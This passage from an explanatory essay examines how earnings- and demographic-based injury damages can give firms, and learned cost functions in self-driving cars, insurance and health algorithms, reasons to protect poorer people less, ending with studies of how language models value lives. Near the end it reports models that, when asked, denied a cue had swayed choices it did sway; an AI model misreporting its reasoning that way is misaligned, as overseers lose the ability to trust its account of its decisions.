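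If the better driver costs $1,800 per child, hiring one gains $200 for the boy but loses $300 for the girl. She would be better off with the ordinary driver and $1,600 in cash. On this view, courts should not make firms buy more safety than the victims would buy for themselves. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell add that governments should help disadvantaged groups through taxes and benefits, because doing so through injury law is less efficient.

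In reality nobody gives the girl $1,600. The $1.5 million she would receive if she were injured makes up for this only if she makes a successful claim and the damages cover her whole loss. Suppose her losses apart from earnings were $2 million and a court would pay half of that. The better driver would then be worth $2,500 to her and $3,000 to the boy, so society would gain by hiring the better driver for both.

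Damages fall short of the harm most clearly when someone dies. Porat notes that most jurisdictions award nothing for the dead person's own loss of the pleasures of life. A firm that minimises payouts gives that loss no weight, so its choices can be inefficient even by economists' standards.

In his draft of the article he published with Kimberly Yuracko in 2017, Avraham argues that a less discriminatory system would also be more efficient, partly because group averages describe individuals badly. For example, if 99 people would each lose $1,000 in an accident and one would lose $101,000, the average loss is $2,000. If courts award the average, firms take too much care around 99 of the 100, so Avraham suggests awarding the median, $1,000. But a firm that can't identify the exceptional person should plan for a loss of $2,000 per person. Awarding $1,000 to all 100 would make it pay $100,000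 for $200,000 of harm. Avraham also found, in a rough check, that lopsided distributions could not in general justify treating men and women as one group.

Avraham is more persuasive about the causes of the wage gaps. If employers expect women to leave, they train and promote them less. Women then have less reason to stay, and when they leave, they seem to confirm the expectation. The resulting wage understates what these women could have produced, and damages based on it lead firms to protect them too little. Avraham concedes that low damages will hardly change how much children invest in their own skills, because serious accidents are rare. But he thinks low damages could still deter adults from dangerous jobs in which employers have less reason to protect them.

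Avraham also argues that society may value equal protection for its own sake. If it does, moving an injury from a boy to a girl saves the firm money but doesn't reduce the harm to society. He admits that nobody has said how much weight equality should have against cost. He answers the objection that taxes are a better tool for redistribution by arguing that real tax systems also cause distortions, so injury law can sometimes redistribute more efficiently.

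Most of these arguments support blended tables, which would leave the surgeon's claim larger than the porter's, but Porat addresses income directly. Rich people will pay more for safety partly because they want to live to enjoy their money. Porat and his co-author Avraham Tabbach argue that this doesn't justify society protecting them more from death, since somebody else will enjoy the money if they die. Future earnings are different because the victim's death prevents them from being earned. Avraham's example is Mark Zuckerberg, whose fortune would survive his death at 70 but would never have existed if he had died at 18. Porat considers the choice between rewarding productivity and valuing everyone equally a value judgement, and sees no conflict between equal value and efficiency.

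He does argue that current law is inefficient on either view, because it combines one standard of care with unequal damages. The table gives the most a firm would spend on care in his example, assuming courts make no mistakes.

| View of what lives and limbs are worth | Low earner: efficient limit | Low earner: actual limit | High earner: efficient limit | High earner: actual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
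| Equal value | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Value rises with income | 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

Low earners get too little care if everyone's life and limbs have equal value, and high earners get too little if that value rises with income. Porat says courts should either award equal damages or vary the standard of care. He suspects that the present mixture of unequal damages and a uniform standard of care is a compromise between efficiency and fairness.

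Two legal theorists deny that the mixture is a defect. Geistfeld (2011), in *The Principle of Misalignment*, argues that such mismatches are normal in tort law, and that punitive damages and criminal penalties can make up for damages that are too low. Porat answers that courts don't routinely impose either in the cases he discusses. Coleman (2012), in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments*, argues that duties and damages fit together in a way particular to tort law, and that none of Porat's examples is a problem when seen that way. Coleman leaves it to others to judge Porat's article as economics, so his objection does not challenge Porat's prediction about how firms behave.

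### What firms are known to do

Yuracko and Avraham repeat in their later article that race-based tables give firms a reason to place more risk in minority communities. Showing that firms act on this incentive is much harder. Ellen Bublick, who agrees that courts should stop using the tables, wrote on Jotwell that Avraham and Yuracko don't fully develop the empirical evidence for their claims.

No leaked document shows a company comparing the damages it would owe to different groups. Avraham's nearest example is a 2005 Wal-Mart memo that proposed adding physical tasks to every job to discourage unhealthy applicants. It shows that a large firm will sort people by what they cost, but the cost was employees' health care, not damages. He also cites a leaked 1991 World Bank memo in which the bank's chief economist, Lawrence Summers, argued for moving polluting industries to low-wage countries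 because the earnings lost to illness and death would be smaller there. Summers later called the passage sardonic. The argument resembles the targeting incentive, but it concerns a country's lost earnings, not a company's liability.

Polluting sites are more common in poor and minority communities in the United States. Avraham cites research on hazardous waste sites that found little support for the idea that this is because poor people move to polluted areas for cheap housing. His most detailed cases involve governments rather than companies. North Carolina put a toxic waste dump in Warren County, where most residents were poor and Black, although the site was scientifically unsuitable. In Dickson County, Tennessee, a landfill contaminated the wells of Black and white families. The county commissioners voted to settle with several white families and ignored a Black family. These cases are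 good evidence of unequal treatment, but the residents' lack of political power explains that treatment at least as well as the small size of their claims.

In health care, a Harvard study of New York hospitals found more injuries from negligence in hospitals with a larger share of minority patients. Lower payouts could be part of the reason, but so could tighter budgets and fewer staff. A 2008 study that Avraham cites as contrary evidence suggests that minority and white patients receive the same standard of care in the same hospital, and that the differences are between hospitals. If doctors were adjusting care to each patient's likely damages, the gap should also appear within hospitals. Lower payouts could still affect how much hospital owners invest in different places.

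Lead paint fits the theory best. The victims are mostly young children, whose awards depend heavily on group averages, and a landlord usually knows who lives in the building. Martha Chamallas argues that low awards for poor minority children give landlords less reason to remove the paint. But these children also tend to live in old buildings, where rents may be too low to pay for the work, so the paint might remain even if damages had no effect on landlords' decisions. A study could test this by comparing the change in lead removal in California after 2020, when the state banned race-based reductions in awards, with the change in states that kept the old rules. If expected damages influence landlords, removal in California should have sped up most in buildings where Black and Latino children live.

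## How payouts enter a learned cost function

Software can act on the targeting incentive even if nobody at the firm has thought about who might get hurt. The liability-minimising robots that Casey predicts need a number for the harm in each possible accident, and past payouts can supply it in several ways, some deliberate and others hard to notice. The less noticeable ways usually involve a learned cost function, whose weights engineers fit to data instead of setting by hand.

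### Writing the price into the code

The most deliberate way for a payout to enter the cost function is for a programmer to type it in. Lemley and Casey (2019) explain in *Remedies for Robots* that a programmer can code a legal rule as either a prohibition or a price. A prohibition is an instruction such as "if the light is red, then do not enter the junction", or equivalently an infinite cost for the act. A price is a finite cost that reflects a small chance of a fine and a somewhat higher chance of a crash. Given a price, the robot runs the light whenever doing so is worth more than that cost.

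Treating a traffic law as a price rather than a prohibition can leave people unequally protected. Suppose running a red light carries an expected fine of $10 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring the person on the crossing. Including the fine, the expected cost is $40 if that person is the surgeon, whose claim would be $3 million, and $20 if it is the porter, whose claim would be $1 million. If running the light would save a delivery van a $30 late fee, the van waits for the surgeon but not for the porter. If it treated the red light as a prohibition, it would wait for both.

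Lemley and Casey expect most legal rules to enter machines as prices, because a prohibition works only if the programmer can list every exception. A car should cross a double yellow line to avoid a child, but perhaps not to avoid a squirrel when a truck is coming the other way. Giving each outcome a weight is easier than listing such exceptions. Goodall's *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (2016) reports that the Stanford researchers Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton also argued against treating traffic laws as hard constraints, since drivers seem to treat most of them as flexible costs.

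The price put on harm doesn't have to come from damages. Lemley and Casey point out that a robot minimises whatever its programmers choose, which for a car might be travel time. But weighing injuries against minutes requires a common unit, and money is an obvious one. In *Misdetection Risk-aware Adaptive LiDAR Sensing for Automotive Driving*, Hogendoorn, Wosten and colleagues use money to justify where a car's laser scanner should focus. They give crosswalks priority because the "financial consequences" of missing a pedestrian far exceed those of overlooking a distant vehicle. Their reasoning distinguishes pedestrians from vehicles, not rich pedestrians from poor ones, but it shows that a price on harm can affect what a car detects as well as how it steers.

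A programmer who wanted to use damages would struggle to find the right figure. Juries disagree about how to turn an injury into dollars, and Lemley and Casey cite estimates of the value of a life from around the world that range from $70,000 to $16.3 million. The company would also have to write its figure down, and a victim's lawyers could obtain it in a lawsuit. Juries have punished companies for openly weighing lives against costs. A line of code that valued surgeons above porters would look as bad in court as the school-bus memo, so a firm that sets its weights by hand will probably use one figure for everybody. Earnings are more likely to affect weights that a system learns from data.

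### Making expected damages the objective

In *Legally grounded fairness objectives*, Holden-Sim, Leech and Aitchison (2020) propose that engineers deliberately use expected damages to make software fairer. They begin with the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Other researchers have proved that, outside trivial cases, a system can't satisfy all such measures of fairness at once, so someone has to decide how much weight each one gets.

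Holden-Sim and colleagues would leave that decision to the courts. They imagine a lawsuit by everyone whom the system treated differently from how the court's preferred measure would have treated them, and they choose the system that minimises the expected damages:

expected damages = Σ_m P(m) × Σ_x C(ŷ, y_m)

Here m is a measure of fairness and P(m) is the probability that the court prefers it. For each person x, ŷ is the system's decision, y_m is the decision under measure m, and C is the damages for the difference between the two decisions, and is zero if they match.

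Suppose a court has a 70 per cent chance of preferring the first of two measures and a 30 per cent chance of preferring the second, and each wrong decision costs $10,000. A system that departs from the first measure for 5 people and from the second for 20 has expected damages of 0.7 × $50,000 + 0.3 × $200,000, or $95,000. A system that departs from the first for 10 people and from the second for 5 has expected damages of 0.7 × $100,000 + 0.3 × $50,000, or $85,000, so the method selects the second system.

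To test the idea, Holden-Sim and colleagues trained their own model on the COMPAS data to predict who belonged in the high-risk class for violent reoffending. Without changing the model, they then searched for the pair of cut-off scores, one for each racial group, with the lowest total cost across three measures. The search replaced a single cut-off of 0.5 with cut-offs of 0.54 and 0.41, which slightly favoured Black defendants.

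| | Single cut-off | Cost-minimising cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups in the share labelled high risk | 0.236 | 0.029 |
| Gap in the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high risk | 0.162 | 0.033 |
| Gap in how often a high-risk label is correct | 0.062 | 0.154 |
| Accuracy | 67.0% | 65.7% |

Two of the gaps shrank greatly and the third more than doubled, with a small loss of accuracy. But the test is weak evidence about real damages. In two further scenarios, Holden-Sim and colleagues used costs of 0 and 1 "in place of true legal costs". When the only cost was for wrongly adding a high-risk label, the cheapest solution was a compromise between two measures of fairness. When they swapped the costs, the cheapest solution satisfied one measure fully and neglected the other. The choice of damages can therefore determine which kind of fairness people get.

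Holden-Sim and colleagues argue for trusting damages because the law is meant to reflect a society's values, and judges set damages to repay the harm a person has suffered. They add that courts are more accountable to the public than the average IT department, and that many court awards are on public record. They concede that courts are imperfect and biased, but think they are unlikely to be more biased than "a lone technical team with no clear incentives towards fairness".

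The method assumes that equal harms lead to equal damages. This held in the scenarios, where a given error cost the same whoever suffered it, but it fails when damages include lost pay. Suppose a court uses the software to decide whom to hold before trial, and anyone wrongly held for ten weeks can claim $10,000 for the loss of liberty plus the wages they missed. Someone on $2,000 a week would claim $30,000, and someone on $500 a week would claim $15,000. Suppose also that releasing a person who then reoffends costs $30,000. If p is the chance of reoffending and C is the claim for wrongful detention, holding the person is cheaper when

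p × $30,000 > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (C + $30,000)

The cut-off is 50 per cent for the higher earner and 33 per cent for the lower earner. If both have a 40 per cent chance of reoffending, the software holds the lower earner and releases the higher earner.

The comparison with a lone technical team doesn't resolve this problem, because even a careless team would avoid it by giving every wrongful detention the same weight. Users could keep the method by leaving lost pay out of C and counting only the $10,000. But they would then be correcting the courts' figures by their own judgement, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

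### Using settlements to measure severity

Engineers can also bring damages into a cost function unintentionally, by using settlements as a proxy for severity when better data are scarce. Goodall notes that a typical American driver crashes only once every 160,000 miles, or about every 12 years, so it takes a long time to learn how likely each kind of crash is. Quantifying the damage is even harder. Insurers know a lot about the cost of a bent bumper, but injuries and deaths are difficult to value.

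Goodall imagines a car that uses past settlements from crash lawsuits to adjust how much room it gives pedestrians in each district. He calls this a "perfectly reasonable, well-intentioned, and efficient" way to control a vehicle. But if pedestrians in some districts settled for less because they were poor, the car would give poor people less room and slightly raise their risk of being hit. Goodall gives no figures for this hypothetical example.

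In an invented example, a firm has records of 200 pedestrian collisions, half in a district called Hill, where the victims earned $80,000 a year on average, and half in Docks, where they earned $40,000. The injuries were the same in both districts. In each, 80 of the 100 victims missed half a year of work and 20 could never work again. Each settlement for a less serious injury was $60,000 for medical care and pain plus half a year's pay. Each settlement for a disabling injury was $560,000 plus 18 years' pay.

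The car can't tell in advance how badly it would hurt someone, so the engineers train a model to predict the settlement from the district alone. Ordinary regression chooses the predictions with the smallest squared errors, and here that means predicting each district's average:

predicted payout = $320,000 + $160,000 × (1 in Hill, 0 in Docks)

The $160,000 is the fitted weight on the district, and all of it is lost pay.

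Next, the car chooses how far to stay from each pedestrian. Suppose that at a gap of 1 metre it hits 12 people for every 100 million it passes, that each extra half-metre halves this risk, and that each extra metre costs 1 cent in delay. If s is the number of extra metres, p(s) is the remaining risk and D is the predicted payout, the car minimises

$0.01 × s + p(s) × D

This has the same form as the formula for care under strict liability, so the remaining risk is again inversely proportional to the payout.

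| | Hill | Docks |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement for a less serious injury | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Settlement for a disabling injury | $2,000,000 | $1,280,000 |
| Average settlement, used as the predicted payout | $480,000 | $320,000 |
| Gap the car leaves | 2.5 metres | 2.2 metres |
| People hit per billion passes | 15 | 22.5 |

A 30-centimetre difference is hard to notice from the pavement, but it makes people in Docks 50 per cent more likely to be hit. If the engineers had used the overall average of $400,000 for both districts, the car would leave about 2.4 metres and hit 18 people per billion passes in each.

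Retraining the model on newer collisions would not correct the weight. Docks would now supply more of the records, but its average settlement would still be $320,000.

The weight also depends on which collisions the file includes. The averages above cover only people who received a settlement. The engineers might add the collisions that led to no claim and record their cost as zero. If 80 per cent of victims in Hill claim and 60 per cent in Docks, the predicted payouts become $384,000 and $192,000. This makes the forecast of the firm's costs more accurate, but the car now leaves half a metre less room in Docks than in Hill, and people in Docks face twice the risk.

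### Why deleting income, race and sex doesn't help

The model in this example never had anyone's income, race or sex. It used only the district, and the settlements did the rest. More generally, a model that engineers fit to payouts learns the average payout given the inputs it has:

predicted payout = the sum, over every level of income, of (chance of that income given the inputs) × (average payout at that income)

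Deleting income from the inputs leaves both terms in place. The prediction still varies with anything that makes a high income more or less likely.

Suppose the engineers delete the district too, and the model has only a camera image that shows whether the street has trees. In Hill, 70 per cent of the collisions happened on streets with trees, compared with 30 per cent in Docks. The predicted payout is then $432,000 with trees and $368,000 without, which restores 40 per cent of the original gap. Suppose the type of parked cars is a second clue that divides the districts in the same proportions, independently of the trees. The prediction is $455,000 when both clues suggest Hill and $345,000 when both suggest Docks, which restores more than two-thirds of the gap. A modern driving system has thousands of inputs, including a detailed map. In a collision with another vehicle, that vehicle's make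 and age can also indicate what the people inside earn.

Lemley and Casey describe the same difficulty with race. A court can order a company to stop its software from using race, but the software may use a substitute, such as the street where a person grew up in a segregated neighbourhood. Removing a trait can also cause new errors. When designers take sex out of tools that predict reoffending, women's scores rise towards men's, although women reoffend less.

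Lemley and Casey are less worried if the substitute is the factor that really matters, such as when family poverty, not race, explains the prediction. They add that punishing the poor more heavily is a separate question. Their distinction offers little reassurance about payouts, because income does affect settlements. A model's prediction of lower settlements in Docks is correct, but it was a mistake to treat settlements as a measure of injury.

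This makes the problem easy to miss. An engineer who compares the model's predictions with new settlements will find them accurate in both districts. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that training on a badly measured proxy can reproduce racial bias on a larger scale, and that such bias is harder to detect than other kinds.

Restricting the inputs can help. For example, the address is necessary for navigation but not for estimating harm. But some inputs that indicate income are also relevant to safety. Road width and speed limits affect how badly a collision hurts someone, and they may differ between rich and poor districts. Training the model on injuries instead of settlements avoids the problem by removing earnings from what it predicts.

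### Premiums, reserves and scores bought from others

A firm's cost function can pick up an earnings weight even if the firm collects no settlement data. Suppose an insurer charges a fleet by the mile and sets the rate for each district from its expected claims. If the fleet injures one pedestrian for every 10 million miles in either district, claims cost 4.8 cents a mile in Hill and 3.2 cents in Docks. The route-planning software adds the premium to the costs of fuel and time. The premium for five miles is 8 cents lower in Docks than in Hill, which would justify a detour of up to 16 seconds through Docks if the firm values time at $18 an hour. The software therefore sends more cars through Docks, although they drive equally carefully in both districts.

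Training data could also come from claims reserves. A reserve is the sum an insurer sets aside when it learns of a claim, before anyone knows the final cost. Settlements can take years, so an engineer who wants recent data might well train on reserves instead. But claims handlers have to allow for the victim's lost pay when they set a reserve, so reserves aren't a cleaner measure of injury than settlements.

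The link to earnings is hardest to see when a company sells a finished score. A supplier might rate the severity of each street's accidents from 0 to 100 by fitting the ratings to claims costs, but the buyer gets a number that isn't in dollars. Lemley and Casey note that programmers aren't usually economists and may resent interference from the legal department. The engineers who use such a score may therefore never ask how the supplier calculated it, and the firm's lawyers may not know that the car uses one.

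A patent owned by the self-driving company Motional is evidence that developers have considered using outside databases of this kind. *Risk processing for vehicles having autonomous driving capabilities* (Chang, Weinstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns where and when accidents are common, using data that could come from government agencies, police departments or insurance companies. The car would then slow down in risky areas or plan a route around them. The patent concerns how often accidents happen, not what they cost, and it doesn't show that any car works this way.

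Counting accidents can still understate the danger to poor people if the counts come from claims. With 100 collisions in each district and the claiming rates used above, an insurer would record 80 in Hill and 60 in Docks, and Docks would look 25 per cent safer. Chang and colleagues deal with a related problem in accident reports from cars and people. Their system treats a danger with few reports as a possible false alarm, but adjusts for crowded areas producing more reports than empty ones. An insurer's records would need a similar adjustment for people who don't claim. The bias could also favour Docks. If Docks has many more accidents than Hill, even an incomplete count might make the car slow down more there.

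### What a ban on demographic tables leaves in the data

Laws like California's change what a court may award from a certain date but leave the awards already on file unchanged. Suppose race-based tables used to cut the average settlement in Docks by 10 per cent, and a state banned them three years ago. In a file that covers ten years evenly, seven-tenths of the settlements would include the cut, so a model trained on the whole file would undervalue injuries in Docks by about 7 per cent for this reason alone. The effect would fade as old cases dropped out of the file, unless the firm also trained on cases from states that still allow the tables.

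The effect of individual earnings would persist under a ban on tables split by race or sex. In the two-district example, the settlements were based on the victims' own pay and the same number of working years for everyone, so the averages would stay at $480,000 and $320,000 and the car would keep the same gaps. An engineer could also recalculate every old award with blended tables, but this would mostly help in cases about children and other people without a pay record.

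A rule that ignored the victim's own pay would do much more to reduce the income differences a model learns. Under China's formula for deaths, a model trained on payments in a single city would learn almost no difference between richer and poorer victims, but one trained on payments from the whole country would still learn that a death in Shanghai costs more than one in Gansu.

A court that discovered an earnings weight might order the company to remove it. Lemley and Casey warn that this is much harder to do when a system has learned the weight than when a programmer has typed it in. The court could require the company to retrain the system from scratch on different data, but Lemley and Casey add that controlling the data doesn't guarantee how the new model will behave.

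### How to find a hidden earnings weight

The simplest test is to change only the district. In a simulator, an auditor can keep the same pedestrian, road and car speed, and switch the location. If the predicted harm falls from $480,000 to $320,000, the difference needs an explanation, which may be innocent, such as a longer drive to the nearest hospital from the first district. If the model relies on trees and parked cars instead of the district itself, the auditor has to change those as well.

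The auditor can use medical records to separate the innocent explanations from the effect of earnings. The auditor fits one model to settlements and another to the severity of the injuries, using the same collisions and the same inputs. In the example, the settlement model rates a collision in Hill as 1.5 times as bad as one in Docks, while the medical model rates them equally. If slow ambulances made injuries in Docks worse, the medical model would rate collisions there as worse, and the settlement model's higher rating for Hill would look even less justified. But if doctors underrate Black patients' injuries, as the research behind Gilboa's argument suggests, both models could share that bias and the comparison would not reveal it.

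Where settlements list their parts separately, the auditor can also subtract lost pay and refit the model. In the example, the average falls to $160,000 in both districts and the weight on the district disappears. This test isn't possible for the many settlements that are a single sum.

Another approach is to compare people to whom the model gives the same score. Mullainathan did this in *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score from a health-care algorithm. For collisions, suppose the engineers add impact speed to the inputs, so that faster collisions get higher predicted payouts. Among collisions that the model scores at $480,000, one in five Hill victims has a disabling injury, compared with one in three Docks victims, so Docks victims have to be hurt more badly to get the same score. Mullainathan also simulated swapping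 patients in and out of a care programme until the last ones admitted from each group were equally healthy, which measures how far the allocation is from one based on need. The equivalent for the car is to adjust the gap until the risk is the same in both districts. Hill would lose about 13 centimetres and Docks would gain about 16.

People outside the company can't run most of these tests, but they can measure how far its cars stay from pedestrians. If the gap usually varies by about half a metre from one pass to the next, 50 passes on similar streets in each district would probably be enough to detect the difference between Hill and Docks. At 15 and 22.5 people hit per billion passes, researchers would need about five billion passes in each district to detect the difference in injuries with the same confidence.

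## Evidence from working AI systems

Nobody has documented a deployed system that protects people according to what their injuries would cost in compensation. Direct evidence would come from a company's cost function, the data behind it, or measurements showing that its machines protect people less when their claims would be smaller. The lack of such evidence is only a weak reason to think no such system exists, because companies rarely publish this kind of software.

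Predicted claim costs could also guide slower decisions, such as which gas main a utility repairs first or which flats an insurer inspects for fire risk. No public evidence from 2025 or 2026 shows a utility, insurer or hospital ranking such work by the compensation likely victims would receive, so the remaining evidence is indirect. Insurers use AI widely. *Beyond the Binary* (Huang, Shamim and colleagues, 2026) lists underwriting, fraud detection, pricing and claim processing among the uses, but these mostly affect who pays and how much, rather than who is kept safe.

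### Spending as a proxy for sickness

The closest documented case is an American health-care algorithm that treated spending as a measure of need. Health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complicated illnesses. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year and did not use race as an input. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

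The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. They therefore had to be sicker to reach the same score. When the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients for sicker Black ones, the Black share of those put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

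They also trained new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label, which is the quantity a model learns to predict.

| Label | Black share of the highest-scoring 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found the same bias. A new version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84 per cent, measured by how much sicker Black patients were than white patients with the same score.

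A later study by Kakani and colleagues (2020) found a similar mistake in a formula that involved no AI. In 2020, the U.S. government distributed much of its COVID-19 relief for hospitals according to their past revenue. Among counties that received the same amount, the study found a heavier burden of disease in those with disproportionately large Black populations.

Settlements are a flawed proxy for harm because they depend partly on the victim's wage, just as health-care spending is a flawed proxy for need because it depends partly on access to care. The health-care case is good evidence that using an amount of money as the training label can create unequal treatment in a large working system without anyone intending it.

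The comparison is weaker for a firm that wants to minimise liability. The hospital was trying to find sick people, so a better label served its purpose. An operator that uses settlements to measure the severity of injuries could correct its mistake in the same way. But if the operator wants to pay out less, settlements are the right label, and switching to injuries would make the system worse at reducing payouts.

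The algorithm also had each patient's own records, whereas a car would have only clues such as the street, so the effect would be weaker. It would also be harder to check for, because the hospital held both bills and test results for the same patients, while an operator may have no medical records for injured people who never claimed.

### How published driving planners measure harm

The most detailed published planner that weighs injuries does not use money. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes this planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the vehicle's path. At each step, it generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. It avoids paths above a maximum risk if it has an alternative, then takes the path with the lowest total penalty for risk, travel time and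 discomfort.

The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm, H, which runs from 0 to 1. H depends mainly on how sharply the collision would change that person's speed. If road user B hits road user A, the formulas are

Δv_A = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

H = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(c0 − c1·Δv_A − c_area))

Here m is mass, v is speed, α is the angle of the collision and c_area reflects the part of the vehicle that is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted c0, c1 and c_area to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. H then approximates the chance of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse.

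Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres a second hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres a second, and H is the same for the surgeon and the porter. In the narrow street, this planner would therefore take the safer path, which runs closer to the surgeon.

Vehicle mass could still make the planner's decisions depend indirectly on income, but in the opposite direction to damages. The same car hitting a stationary vehicle would change the speed of a 2,000-kilogram SUV by 4.3 metres a second and that of a 1,000-kilogram hatchback by 6. If richer people tend to drive heavier vehicles, the planner will take slightly more care around poorer drivers, which is justified because a crash would hurt them more.

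Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age, sex and quality of life. They also declined to rank death against lifelong disability, a ranking that compensation schemes produce automatically.

The cost for risk combines four principles. The first three are to reduce the average risk, the differences between people's risks and the worst harm that anyone could suffer. The fourth is to give less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule. This resembles the fault rules in liability law, and Geisslinger and colleagues mention claims settlement when they explain why the rear driver is responsible for a rear-end collision. Unlike the contributory negligence rule in Casey's example, the fourth principle never reduces a careless person's weight to zero. The planner also does not weight people's risks by the damages they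 would be owed.

In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, the planner put pedestrians and cyclists at lower risk than a planner that protected only its own vehicle. The simulation left out the responsibility principle because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The planner is open-source research software, so the results don't show how any commercial fleet drives.

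*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent design that doesn't estimate injuries. Its path cost has four terms: length, smoothness, distance from obstacles and compliance with traffic rules. A separate monitor scores the path from the points of view of a policymaker, a cyclist and the driver. The cyclist's score falls if the car comes too close or follows too closely for too long. If any score drops below its threshold, the car plans again. Neither the path cost nor the scores depend on who the cyclist is.

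These two designs show that an automated car can weigh risks without putting a price on the people around it, but they reveal less about what companies do in private. Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula is already partly learned, since its coefficients come from crash data. It doesn't weight harm by earnings because the outcome it was fitted to predict was medical injury. An engineer who fitted a similar model to settlements and included the street as an input could produce the unequal gaps that Goodall imagined.

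### Counting claims and adding up their cost

Insurance claims are used publicly to measure the safety of driverless cars. Researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo published the best-known example in December 2024. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to two injury claims and nine property damage claims. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have led to about 26 and 78. The researchers counted liability claims, which other people make against the driver or operator, but did not compare what those claims cost.

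Counting claims gives the surgeon's and the porter's equal weight, but adding up costs gives a very different picture, even before considering anyone's earnings. Bahnsen (2026), in *Auto Claims Payout Trends in the Age of Generative AI*, reports that by 2025 motor insurers were handling about one injury claim for every four vehicle-damage claims. The injury claims accounted for 52.3 per cent of the total cost, so on average each cost about 4.4 times as much as a vehicle-damage claim.

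If a fleet causes 50 injury claims in the Hill district, where settlements averaged $480,000, and 50 in the Docks district, where they averaged $320,000, the claims cost $40 million in total. If the fleet's software shifts ten of these claims from Hill to Docks, the total falls to $38.4 million, but the number of claims stays at 100. The shift therefore saves $1.6 million for a manager who has to reduce the cost of claims, but doesn't help one who has to reduce their number.

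Claim counts also depend partly on income, because poorer victims seem less likely to claim. Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers in the same area removes much of this distortion, because people injured by human drivers in poorer areas also claim less often.

A low total of injury claims doesn't show that a fleet protects everyone equally. Researchers would have to compare injuries across richer and poorer districts to check that, and two claims are far too few for such a comparison.

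### Which lives language models choose

No language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text) is publicly known to decide whom a machine puts at risk. But companies increasingly use these models as agents that make choices on people's behalf, so researchers have tried to infer how much weight the models' choices give to different lives.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models thousands of pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people in one country or in another. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the order reversed, then found the set of scores that best explained the choices. For each country they fitted a curve:

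U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, U is the score, and a and b are fitted constants. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan than for the United States, one Japanese life has the same score as ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues reported roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the model's choices, lives in the United States also ranked below lives in China, which ranked below lives in Pakistan. Ranking lives by expected earnings would give nearly the reverse order.

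The exchange rate is easy to over-interpret because it comes from fitted curves rather than from a direct choice between ten Americans and one Japanese person. The model was also asked which "state of the world" it would prefer, which isn't quite the same as being asked whom it would save.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the forced choice itself produced the result. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, some countries came out ahead. When they added a neutral answer to make a five-point scale, the model chose "No preference" every time. This is a serious objection to the claim that GPT-4o assigns a fixed value to each nationality. The forced answers may still matter for a machine that has to pass on one side or the other, though there would normally be better grounds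 for that choice than nationality.

Wealth has a larger effect than nationality in newer models, and the effect favours the poor. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between saving a group of poor people and a group of rich people, using every combination of group sizes from one to ten. On average, the models saved the rich group 25 per cent of the time, whereas a model that chose only by group size would have saved it half the time.

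The rich group is the larger one in 45 of the 100 combinations. The models must have not chosen it in at least 20 of those 45, even if they never chose it in the other 55. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, almost always saved the larger group when the groups differed by age, sex, handedness or nationality, but not when they differed by wealth. It saved the poor group 85 per cent of the time when it answered immediately and 74 per cent when it reasoned in writing first.

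A system that minimised liability would favour the rich, so these results do not suggest that models have absorbed the targeting incentive from their training text. But the models' preference for the poor is unstable. Short cues favouring the rich, such as a sentence saying that the user would prefer to save them, raised the average share for the rich to 37 per cent, while cues favouring the poor lowered it to 15 per cent. About 18 per cent of the significant effects in the life-saving test went against the cue. In 78 per cent of cases where the researchers asked a model about such a reversal, it identified the cue and denied that the cue had affected its choice. Asking a model is therefore a poor way to find out whether income influenced its decision.

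The preference for saving the poor doesn't carry over to other judgements either. Blandfort and colleagues gave the same five models short stories and asked which of two people fitted an unflattering description, a question with no right answer. The models picked the low-income person 68 per cent of the time. A model that would save the porter first might still be more likely to conclude that he caused the accident.

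### The price of an hour

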